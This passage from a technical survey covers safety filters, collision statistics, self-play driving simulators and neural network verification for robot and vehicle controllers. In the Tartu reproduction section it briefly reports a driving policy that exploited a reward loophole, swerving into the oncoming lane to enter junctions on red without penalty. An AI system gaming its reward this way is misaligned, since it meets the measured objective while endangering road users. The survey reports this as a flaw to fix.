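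A filter that ignores braking limits may intervene too late. The earlier robot brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. With a gain of 1, the filter begins to slow it at a clearance of 2.5 m, and the brakes are just strong enough to keep the robot within the falling speed limit. With a gain of 5, the filter still allows 2 m/s at a clearance of 0.9 m, which is too short for the robot to stop.

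The remedy is to include speed in the barrier function. For braking at a constant rate b, a suitable choice is

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

This is zero when the robot has just enough room to stop 0.5 m from the wall. Ma and colleagues use a more general formula with an adjustable weight on the speed towards the obstacle. Finding a function that works in every state is much harder for a robot with many joints. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) names finding such a function and the motors' limits as the main difficulties in using these filters.

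### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which the previous section used for training costs, can calculate the safe set so that the designer doesn't have to guess it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle. The controller tries to avoid a collision, while the disturbance tries to cause one and can react instantly to the controller's choices. The states from which the disturbance can force a collision form the backward reachable set, and all other states are safe.

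Let G(x) be the smallest clearance the robot will have if both sides play as well as possible. The safest action is then

a*(x) = the action a that maximises [ minimum over disturbances b of ∇G(x) · f(x, a, b) ]

where f now gives the rate of change of the state for each action and disturbance. The safest action is the one that does most to raise G, or least to lower it, under the worst disturbance.

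For the braking robot, the disturbance could be the dusty floor, on which it needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the robot has to keep 0.5 m clear, the filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the clearance falls to 1.83 m, then brakes as hard as possible. The barrier filter with a gain of 1 would start slowing the robot at 2.5 m.

A filter that acts only at the boundary of the safe set leaves the policy as much freedom as possible, but its interventions can be abrupt. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns a precomputed safe set into a barrier function, so that a designer can choose how early the filter intervenes.

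Reachability calculations usually need a grid of states, as Berkenkamp and colleagues' method does, so they become impractical when the system has many state variables. Designers therefore often use a simplified model or split the problem into smaller parts.

#### A drone and a fan

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used a reachability filter while a real drone learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The filter modeled the drone as a point mass. A Gaussian process estimated from flight data how far the drone's motion differed from this model, and the researchers used the estimate to set the range of disturbances. The drone learned a suitable controller without crashing.

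They then switched on a fan, which pushed the drone in a way the model did not account for. With the filter alone, the drone could still hit the ground, because the disturbance was outside the assumed range. A second version of the filter also checked whether the drone's measured motion fitted the model. When it did not, the filter applied its safe action early and moved the drone away from the region affected by the fan.

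### Filters that keep a backup plan

A predictive filter avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance. Instead, it checks whether the robot could still reach safety after taking the proposed action. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's version, the filter searches at every step for a sequence of N actions that

- starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed action
- keeps the robot within its safety and motor limits throughout
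- ends in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

For a wheeled robot among stationary obstacles, the terminal set could be all collision-free positions where the robot is at rest. If the filter finds a plan that begins with the proposed action, it lets the robot take that action and stores the rest of the plan as a backup. If a plan exists only for a slightly different first action, the robot takes that action instead.

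When the filter finds no new full-length plan, it searches for one that is a step shorter. If the model is exact, such a plan always exists, because the unused part of the last plan is one. The robot can continue this way until it reaches the terminal set.

The planning horizon N limits how fast the robot may travel. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and brakes at 2 m/s², a five-step plan can bring it to rest only from 1 m/s or less. The filter would reject 2 m/s even in an empty hall. A longer horizon raises this limit, but each search takes more computation.

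When the model is uncertain, the filter applies tighter limits to later steps of the plan. If the position error could grow by 1 cm per step, the tenth step has to stay at least 10 cm further from obstacles. Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantee that the robot then stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting. The method started with little data, all from near the bottom of the swing.

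*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three related designs and compares them by the set of states in which each leaves the policy alone.

The main differences between the four kinds of filter are:

| Filter | What the designer supplies | What replaces an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Rules in temporal logic and a finite abstraction of the environment | An action the rules allow |
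| Control barrier function | The function h and a model of how actions change it | The nearest action that satisfies the condition |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion and the range of disturbances | The safest action, once the robot reaches the boundary |
| Predictive filter | A model for planning and a terminal safe set | The nearest action that leaves a backup plan |

### How filters fail

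All four kinds of filter depend on knowing where the obstacles are. If a glass door stands 1 m away but the LiDAR detects only the wall 6 m away, the barrier filter with a gain of 1 allows 5.5 m/s. A filter cannot protect against an obstacle missing from its input, and the policy may be using the same input.

Even with perfect sensing, a safety filter may have no safe action to choose. For example, a robot might be in a narrow aisle with a wall 1 m ahead and a cart 0.7 m behind, approaching at 1 m/s. With a gain of 1 and a required clearance of 0.5 m on both sides, the robot must drive at no more than 0.5 m/s to satisfy the front constraint and at least 0.8 m/s to satisfy the rear one, so the quadratic programme has no solution.

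Motor limits can cause the same conflict even when there is only one obstacle. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for robots with linear equations of motion. The tests show in advance whether the programme has a solution throughout a given region.

Predictive filters have a similar weakness, since a small difference between the model and the real robot can leave them without a valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second calculation that always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This calculation guides the robot back to states where the original filter works, although the robot may violate its constraints on the way.

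A filter can also prevent a collision but keep the robot from reaching its goal. If the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy drives straight at it, the barrier filter reduces the forward speed to zero at the edge of the required clearance. The policy commands no sideways movement, so the robot stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that such filters can create false resting points like this one. They can also make a robot circle endlessly or move further and further away, even if the original controller would always have brought it to the goal.

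In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Elnagdi (2026) measured how often robots got stuck. Three simulated robots had to move in formation, with a predictive filter that strongly penalized plans close to obstacles or other robots. None collided in tests with four to eight obstacles, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 90.3% to 71.4% as the number of obstacles rose, and the remaining runs timed out. Success also fell as teams grew, from 99% with three robots to 70% with eight, again without collisions. Elnagdi attributes the timeouts partly to the filter's caution and partly to the policy, which had trained with only three robots and no moving obstacles.

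### Filtering in training as well

A designer can add a filter to a trained policy without retraining it. But the policy has not learned how the filter changes its actions, so it may keep choosing actions that the filter rejects. Training with the filter exposes the policy to these corrections and can prevent collisions during learning.

The learning algorithm then needs a rule for handling the unsafe action that the policy proposed but the robot never executed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first penalizes the unsafe proposal, which discourages the policy from repeating it but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The second gives the proposal the reward that the safe replacement earned, so training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with either option.

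Elnagdi penalized the policy for proposing actions that differed from the filter's. The robots took 1,000 episodes to learn to keep their formation to within 0.5 m on average with the filter, and about 4,000 without it. Elnagdi then tested the trained policy with the filter on and off, and also added the filter to MASAC and MADDPG, two other algorithms for training several robots. The table gives results from 1,000 runs with obstacles.

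| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elnagdi's, filter on | 96.2% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Elnagdi's, filter off after training | 96.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| MASAC, no filter | 51.8% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| MASAC, retrained with filter | 60.3% | 0% | 39.7% |
| MADDPG, no filter | 6.6% | 81.5% | 11.9% |
| MADDPG, retrained with filter | 7.6% | 0% | 92.4% |

The filter prevented collisions in every case, but with the weaker policies, most runs that would have collided timed out instead. Elnagdi's own policy had learned to navigate well enough to succeed almost as often without the filter, but 25 of its 1,000 unfiltered runs ended in a collision.

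### CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) designed the training method in *CBF-RL* so that the robot could later work without a filter. They argue that an explicit filter is hard to use on a humanoid robot because the robot's state estimates are noisy and its computing power is limited. Their method therefore uses a barrier filter only in simulation and adds a reward term that teaches the policy to propose safe actions itself.

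With a single constraint, the quadratic programme has an exact solution, so the simulator does not need to run a solver. If a = ∇h and b = −αh, the filter leaves the proposed velocity v unchanged when a · v ≥ b. Otherwise it executes

v_safe = v + (b − a · v) a / ‖a‖²

The extra reward term is

min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part penalizes a proposal in proportion to how far it violates the barrier condition. The second penalizes any difference between the proposed and the safe velocity, up to a maximum of 1. Both are zero when the proposal is safe.

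In the wall example, the policy requests 2 m/s where the limit is 1 m/s. The first part of the penalty is −1, and the second is −0.98 with σ = 0.5. Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100 in their navigation task, which would make the penalty about 198 for that step. The robot could earn at most 20 for progress in a step, and the penalty for a collision was 1. The policy therefore learned mainly from penalties for dangerous proposals, which it received even though the filter prevented the collisions.

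#### Taking the filter away

Yang and colleagues tested each part of the method on a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The robot, obstacles and goal had random positions. The table shows the success rate in 1,000 test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
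| Extra reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy that trained with the filter alone became dependent on it. When the filter was removed, the policy did worse than one that had trained with no protection. The filter had prevented it from experiencing collisions, and nothing in its reward discouraged it from proposing unsafe actions.

The extra reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the policy itself. Adding the filter during training raised the policy's success rate in unfiltered tests by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 tests. But when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the combined method succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the extra reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

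#### A humanoid robot without a filter

Yang and colleagues then trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them from simulation to the real robot without further training. The policy sets target positions for 12 joints in the lower body, 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, the barrier function treats the robot and each obstacle as circles on the floor:

h = distance between centres − radius of robot − radius of obstacle

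The real robot located obstacles with a depth camera. When an operator's command would have driven it into one, it changed its velocity and avoided the obstacle without a run-time filter.

For climbing stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step, to keep the robot from catching its toes. The robot had no camera view of the stairs and sensed its own joints and movement instead. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and outdoor concrete steps of about the same height. In an indoor test with 30 cm steps, it climbed up and down, while a policy trained without the barrier method caught its feet and stumbled.

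These trials show that the learned behaviour can transfer to a complex machine. They cannot be used to estimate risk, because Yang and colleagues give no success or collision rates for the real robot.

### What guarantee remains without the filter

Yang and colleagues prove that the filter keeps a simple robot close to the safe set even though the simulator advances in discrete steps. If the robot moves exactly at the commanded velocity and every action satisfies the barrier condition, then after k steps

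h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

Here Δt is the length of a step, and μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The theorem requires αΔt to be at most 1 and the robot to stay in a bounded region. With a gain of 1, steps of 0.005 seconds and an error of 0.01 mm per step, the robot could cross the boundary by at most 2 mm.

This result no longer applies once the filter is off, because nothing forces each action to satisfy the condition. The extra reward only penalizes violations during training, and a neural network may respond differently in situations it has rarely encountered. The humanoid fits the theorem's assumptions less closely, because its body does not move exactly at the commanded velocity.

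The remaining evidence comes from tests. The policy trained with both parts of CBF-RL failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter and 1.0% with it. In Elnagdi's tests, turning the filter off raised the collision rate from zero to 2.5%. Where a filter can run reliably, leaving it on gives such a policy a second safeguard, which it should seldom need if it has learned to propose safe actions.

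### Shields that adapt

A fixed filter has to be cautious enough for the worst conditions the robot may meet. Elnagdi therefore trained a second policy to adjust a predictive filter while the robot was moving. This policy gave nearby obstacles more weight when they mattered and otherwise let the robot follow the navigation policy more closely. In the harder simulated environments, the robot never collided when it used a fixed filter, but it reached fewer goals than with any other method. The adjustable filter let it reach more goals while keeping collisions close to zero.

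A filter can also adapt to changes in the robot or the floor. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied friction, mass, gravity and other properties without giving the policy their values. Their shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several neural networks' outputs. It computes the weights from the robot's recent movements, so the predictions can adapt to a different floor without retraining.

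When the robot is near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and scores each one:

score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

L limits how quickly the safety margin can change with the state. Γ is an error bound that the shield keeps adjusting so that about 98% of its prediction errors fall within it. If an action has a predicted margin of 0.3 m, L is 1 and Γ is 0.05 m, the score is 0.2 and the action passes. If the robot then drives onto a slippery floor and Γ rises to 0.2 m, the score falls to −0.1 and the shield rejects the same action. If every sampled action fails, the robot takes the one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

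Kwon and colleagues tested the shield in *Safety-Gymnasium* with more obstacles than in training and with hidden physical properties outside the training range. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, balanced return and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden properties. The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute.

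Their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the share of predictions that fall outside the error bound, and ε accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With δ at 2% and ε at zero, this still allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, not far below the usual limit of 25. If ε is 5%, it allows 69.

The prediction networks learned from 1,000 simulated episodes, and Kwon and colleagues warn that the shield may fail if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly. They call this risk "false confidence" and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection. They tested the shield only in simulation.

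## Measuring and verifying a trained controller

Engineers can check a trained controller by running it many times and counting its collisions, by searching for situations where it fails, or by proving mathematically what its network can output. Counting is the simplest method, but showing that collisions are rare takes a very large number of trials.

### How much driving without a collision is enough

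Suppose a robot has the same probability p of colliding on every trial, whatever happened on the others. The probability that it completes n trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does complete them, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is about 3/n.

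Elnagdi's 1,000 filtered runs without a collision therefore show only that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. The exact formula is better for small samples. By that formula, a drone that avoids an obstacle on all ten test flights could still fail on up to 26% of flights.

For a vehicle, each kilometre can count as a trial. Showing that a car has less than one collision per million km takes about 3 million km of collision-free driving. At an average of 50 km/h, a single car would need nearly seven years of non-stop driving to cover that distance. If it has one collision along the way, the required distance rises to 4.7 million km, and with two it rises to 6.3 million.

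A controller that only just meets the target will almost always fail this test. If it averages one collision per million km, it has a 5% chance of driving 3 million km without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to average one collision per 28 million km.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the controller stays the same. A thousand runs along an empty corridor provide little evidence of how the controller will behave in a crowded one, and strictly speaking, engineers who retrain the network have to start counting trials again.

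### Gigaflow's three million kilometres

A controller can cover the distance much faster in a simulator than on roads. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. The policy learned through self-play, which means interacting with copies of itself, and used no human driving data. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. It drove 1.6 billion km in less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

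Each road user earned reward for reaching its goals and staying in its lane, and lost reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. It had its own random weights on these terms, which the researchers could change after training to make the policy more cautious or more aggressive.

Some skills appeared only after billions of training steps. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway, and the cars had to merge. After 100 million steps, they left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars from the furthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, every car got through without incident. The full training run took more than a trillion steps, compared with 300 million for CaRL.

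The trained policy averaged over 3 million simulated km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. But for the simulated test they reduced the random noise in the vehicles' motion, let the policy make decisions more often, and set every road user's weights to prioritise safety. The 3 million km figure therefore applies only to traffic in which every road user is a careful copy of the same policy.

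The same policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks where other programs controlled the traffic. One of them, Waymax, replays scenes that Waymo's cars recorded on real roads. There, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined them all and attributed 182 to scenes that began with a collision or to simulated drivers that the policy couldn't avoid. They judged the other five to be the policy's fault.

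Each scene covers less than 100 m, so the whole test covered less than 4,410 km, or less than 900 km per at-fault collision. Perception errors in the recorded data and erratic simulated drivers contributed to those five collisions, so this rate isn't a fair estimate for real roads either. However, it is over 3,000 times the rate in the self-play test, which shows how much the collision rate depends on the other drivers.

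### An attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask et al. reported an attempt to build a similar system for the city of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. They trained two policies by self-play on a map with 436 km of lanes. One used a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the other used a simpler design called Deep Sets. Both networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer policy trained on 57 years of simulated driving and the Deep Sets policy on 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

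The first three rows of the table give the driving score on sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, where 100 is perfect.

| Test | Transformer | Deep Sets | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard routes | 29 | 30 | 93 |
| LAV routes | 17 | 27 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes | 23 | 18 | 92 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 2.20% | 4.32% | 0.43% |

The Transformer policy scored low in CARLA mostly because it broke traffic rules and failed to complete its routes, not because of collisions. Over the three sets of routes, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which Sisask et al. consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. Of the vehicle collisions, five were side-swipes, three happened while the car was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop. In the other five, another vehicle drove into the car or the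 route began with a collision.

Some of the red-light violations came from a loophole in the reward. At a red light, the training simulator penalised a car for crossing a line across the lane entering the junction. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swerve into that lane and enter the junction without a penalty. Sisask et al. found this behaviour in about 16% of the 110 violations they examined. Most of the others happened because CARLA uses a stricter definition of running a red light.

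Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although its traffic-light reward was very similar, as far as Sisask et al. could tell. More training may have removed the problem, or the two simulators may differ in some unpublished detail. Sisask et al. suggest fixing the problem directly by penalising a car for driving through the junction while the light is red.

They also built 63 scenes in which two cars would collide at a junction if neither slowed down. None of the cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies of the policy had learned in self-play to avoid each other without following the right of way. This could cause collisions in real traffic, because a human driver on the main road would not expect the other car to pull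 out.

A car's own collision penalty also gives it limited protection from other cars. In the last part of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car whose collision penalty had a weight below 0.1, although such cars made up only about a tenth of the traffic. The weight of the other car's penalty made little difference. Gigaflow's 3-million-km test included no cars with such low weights.

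### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to give a self-play policy human conventions. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained the policy by self-play and penalised it for differing from that network:

loss = PPO loss + λ × average KL divergence between the imitator and the policy

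Training minimises this loss, in which a fixed weight, λ = 0.075, sets how closely the policy must follow the imitator. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training took 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

In the test, the policy controlled one car in 10,000 unseen nine-second scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. It caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes when trained without human data, 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data and 0.6% with three hours. A model trained only by imitation, on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Human data also reduced the share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, from 23% to 2%.

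The number of training maps had a larger effect. A map here is one scene's road layout plus the starting positions and goals of its road users. With 30 minutes of human data, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% with 10 maps to 0.7% with 50,000. The next table gives the at-fault collision rate in 200 harder scenes, where the car's path crossed those of many other road users.

| Training maps | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
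|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 maps, and the next 40,000 brought none in these scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues give inconsistent rates for ordinary scenes when no human data is used: 2.1% in their main results but 0.5% to 1% in their analysis of the number of maps. If the lower figure were right, the human data would hardly have helped in ordinary scenes, but the results for the harder scenes support a benefit.

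At a rate of 0.7% per nine-second scene, the car causes a collision about once every 21 minutes. Real drivers would prevent some of these collisions by braking or swerving, which recorded drivers can't do in response to the car. Even so, 21 minutes is far less than 17.5 years, and the two tests differ mainly in how the other road users behave.

### What simulated kilometres leave out

Driving more kilometers in a simulator does not reveal dangers that the simulator leaves out. Gigaflow's policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the 3 million km of simulated driving did not test whether a car could detect those vehicles with cameras or LiDAR. Sisask et al. also assumed perfect observation, and they name hidden objects and detection errors as barriers to using their policy on the road.

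The camera-based policy of Rowe and colleagues gives some idea of how much perception affects performance. Its teacher learned by a method adapted from Gigaflow, but the policy itself completed only about half of each route on average in a photorealistic simulator. Other differences between the two simulators may explain part of the shortfall.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gigaflow also leaves out construction zones, groups of crashed cars and pedestrians who cross where they shouldn't. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all its road users, including pedestrians, move according to the same equations as a bicycle. Errors in a vehicle's simulated motion can matter as much as missing objects. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask et al. randomly varied the car's response to steering and acceleration during training.

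Human behaviour is harder to add. *SPACeR* (2025) says one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads is that they differ from human drivers, so they may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

Road records include all these factors, but they measure the whole vehicle. For example, the self-driving company PlusAI (2026) says its system builds on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, and it is adding self-play reinforcement learning to practise rare situations. A low crash rate for such a vehicle could be due to the learned policy, the sensors, the human driving data or other safeguards. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the company would have to drive versions with and without it for millions of kilometres each and compare them.

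### Searching for failures

Random tests consist mostly of uneventful driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one scene out of 1,000, and the policy hits the pedestrian in 10% of those scenes. An engineer needs about 30,000 randomly sampled scenes for a 95% chance of observing such a collision, but only 29 if every trial stages the pedestrian stepping out.

The 10% collision rate from the deliberate test applies only to the situation tested. To estimate the rate on the road, the engineer has to multiply it by how often that situation occurs, 0.1% here, and add the collision rate contributed by all other situations. Searching for failures is therefore a good way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of overall risk.

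It also depends on knowing what makes a scene difficult. Cornelisse and colleagues chose their 200 harder scenes from 10,000 by counting how often the car's recorded path crossed the paths of others. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.6% of them, almost four times its overall rate of 0.7%. But these scenes are only 2% of the 10,000, so they account for about 0.05 percentage points of the overall rate. More than nine in ten collisions happened in scenes ranked as easier by this measure.

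Engineers can also generate new scenes instead of selecting recorded ones. Wu and colleagues take the road layout from real maps and add crashed cars, construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians, and vehicles of random sizes and driving styles. They trained a policy on these scenes, and it achieved the best score on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult situations.

Simulated drivers can also provoke near-collisions on purpose. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that these drivers must be reliable, because otherwise engineers cannot tell a fault in the controller from a fault in the test. Leading models that imitate human drivers collided in 5% to 6% of scenes in which the real drivers hardly ever collided. At that rate, a test with 1,000 scenes would produce 50 to 60 collisions that might have nothing to do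 with the controller.

If engineers can access the network itself, they can calculate how each input affects the output and change the inputs step by step towards a failure. This is usually much faster than trying inputs at random, but it can miss failures. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems for checking verification software, includes networks with failures deliberately hidden from this kind of search.

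### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set, including those that nobody has tried. A program called a verifier tries to prove a statement of the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) is in the set Y

For example, X could be all clearances from 0.4 to 0.8 m, and Y all speeds up to 1 m/s.

Most networks that verifiers can handle consist largely of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Take a tiny network that receives the clearance d and has two such neurons:

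a = max(0, 2d) and b = max(0, d)

The controller's speed command is v = a − b, where a and b both depend on the clearance d. For d from 0.4 to 0.8 m, a lies between 0.8 and 1.6 and b between 0.4 and 0.8. A simple verifier subtracts the lowest b from the highest a and gets an upper bound of 1.2 for v, which is too high to prove that v stays within the limit. But a and b can't take those two values at the same clearance.

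The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.6 m. In the lower half, v is at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and in the upper half at most 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. Both results are within the limit, so the proof is complete. The best tools calculate tighter bounds, but they also work by bounding and splitting. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or no answer if time runs out.

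Verifying a large network may require a huge number of splits. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes on its weighted sum, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of neuron states.

### From ACAS Xu to the tools of 2026

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks and the properties to prove. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advice. A property might require that the network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

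Katz and colleagues published the ten properties in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the early work, solving one problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 competition allowed each tool 116 seconds per problem.

The competition's main section had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, one of which was ACAS Xu. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

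Verifiers can now handle some very large networks, but only for narrow questions. The largest in the competition had 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and the properties concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images. Another set of problems tests whether a vision network for indoor robots still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly. The movements are as small as 0.01 mm, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which is much less than a mobile robot moves between two images.

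The verifiers can also be wrong. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### From one command to a whole journey

Whether a robot avoids collisions depends on a sequence of commands and on how the robot responds to them, so a proof about one command does not show that it will avoid them. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns only the network's output, from closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a moving system. A closed-loop property could be that a car keeps a safe distance for the next ten seconds.

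One way to prove this is to calculate, step by step, every position the robot could reach. Suppose a robot is between 1.9 and 2.1 m from a wall, and the verifier proves that the network commands a speed of between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s toward the wall at all these distances. After 0.1 seconds, the robot's distance from the wall is between 1.80 and 2.02 m. The range has grown from 20 to 22 cm because the verifier has to allow for the closest position and the highest speed together, even if the network always slows down near the wall. Over many steps, the range can grow until it includes the wall, and the proof fails even though the robot is safe.

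A safety certificate avoids this problem. It is a second network that labels each state as safe or not. The verifier has to prove two statements about every state that the certificate labels safe:

- the robot is not in collision
- after the policy's next action, the robot is again in a state labelled safe.

If both hold, a robot that starts in a labelled state never collides, however long it runs. Control barrier functions rely on the same reasoning. The 2026 competition included problems of this kind, called cersyve, which combine the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion in one network. They have only two to six state variables and a few thousand weights, so they are much simpler than a controller that steers a robot using 1,200 LiDAR distances.

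### What the proof takes for granted

A closed-loop proof needs a model of how the machine moves. In one set of competition problems, the verifier has to prove that a small network keeps a simulated drone stable. To make the problem easier, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network that approximates them. The proof applies to that approximation, and a real drone whose motors respond more slowly may behave differently.

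Cameras are harder to model than motion because no simple formula describes every image a camera could produce. One set of verification problems concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The designers connected it to a second network that generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check the steering network on every image the second network can produce, but the proof does not cover objects on the taxiway that never appear in those images.

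Engineers can allow for a known sensor error by enlarging the set of inputs the verifier checks. For the network above, suppose the true clearance is between 0.4 and 0.8 m, but the sensor may overestimate it by up to 0.3 m. The verifier then has to cover readings of up to 1.1 m. It finds a counterexample at 1.1 m, where the network commands 1.1 m/s, which is over the limit. The engineer can retrain the network and verify it again. But enlarging the input set works only for errors with a known bound, so the proof does not cover a glass door that the LiDAR misses altogether.
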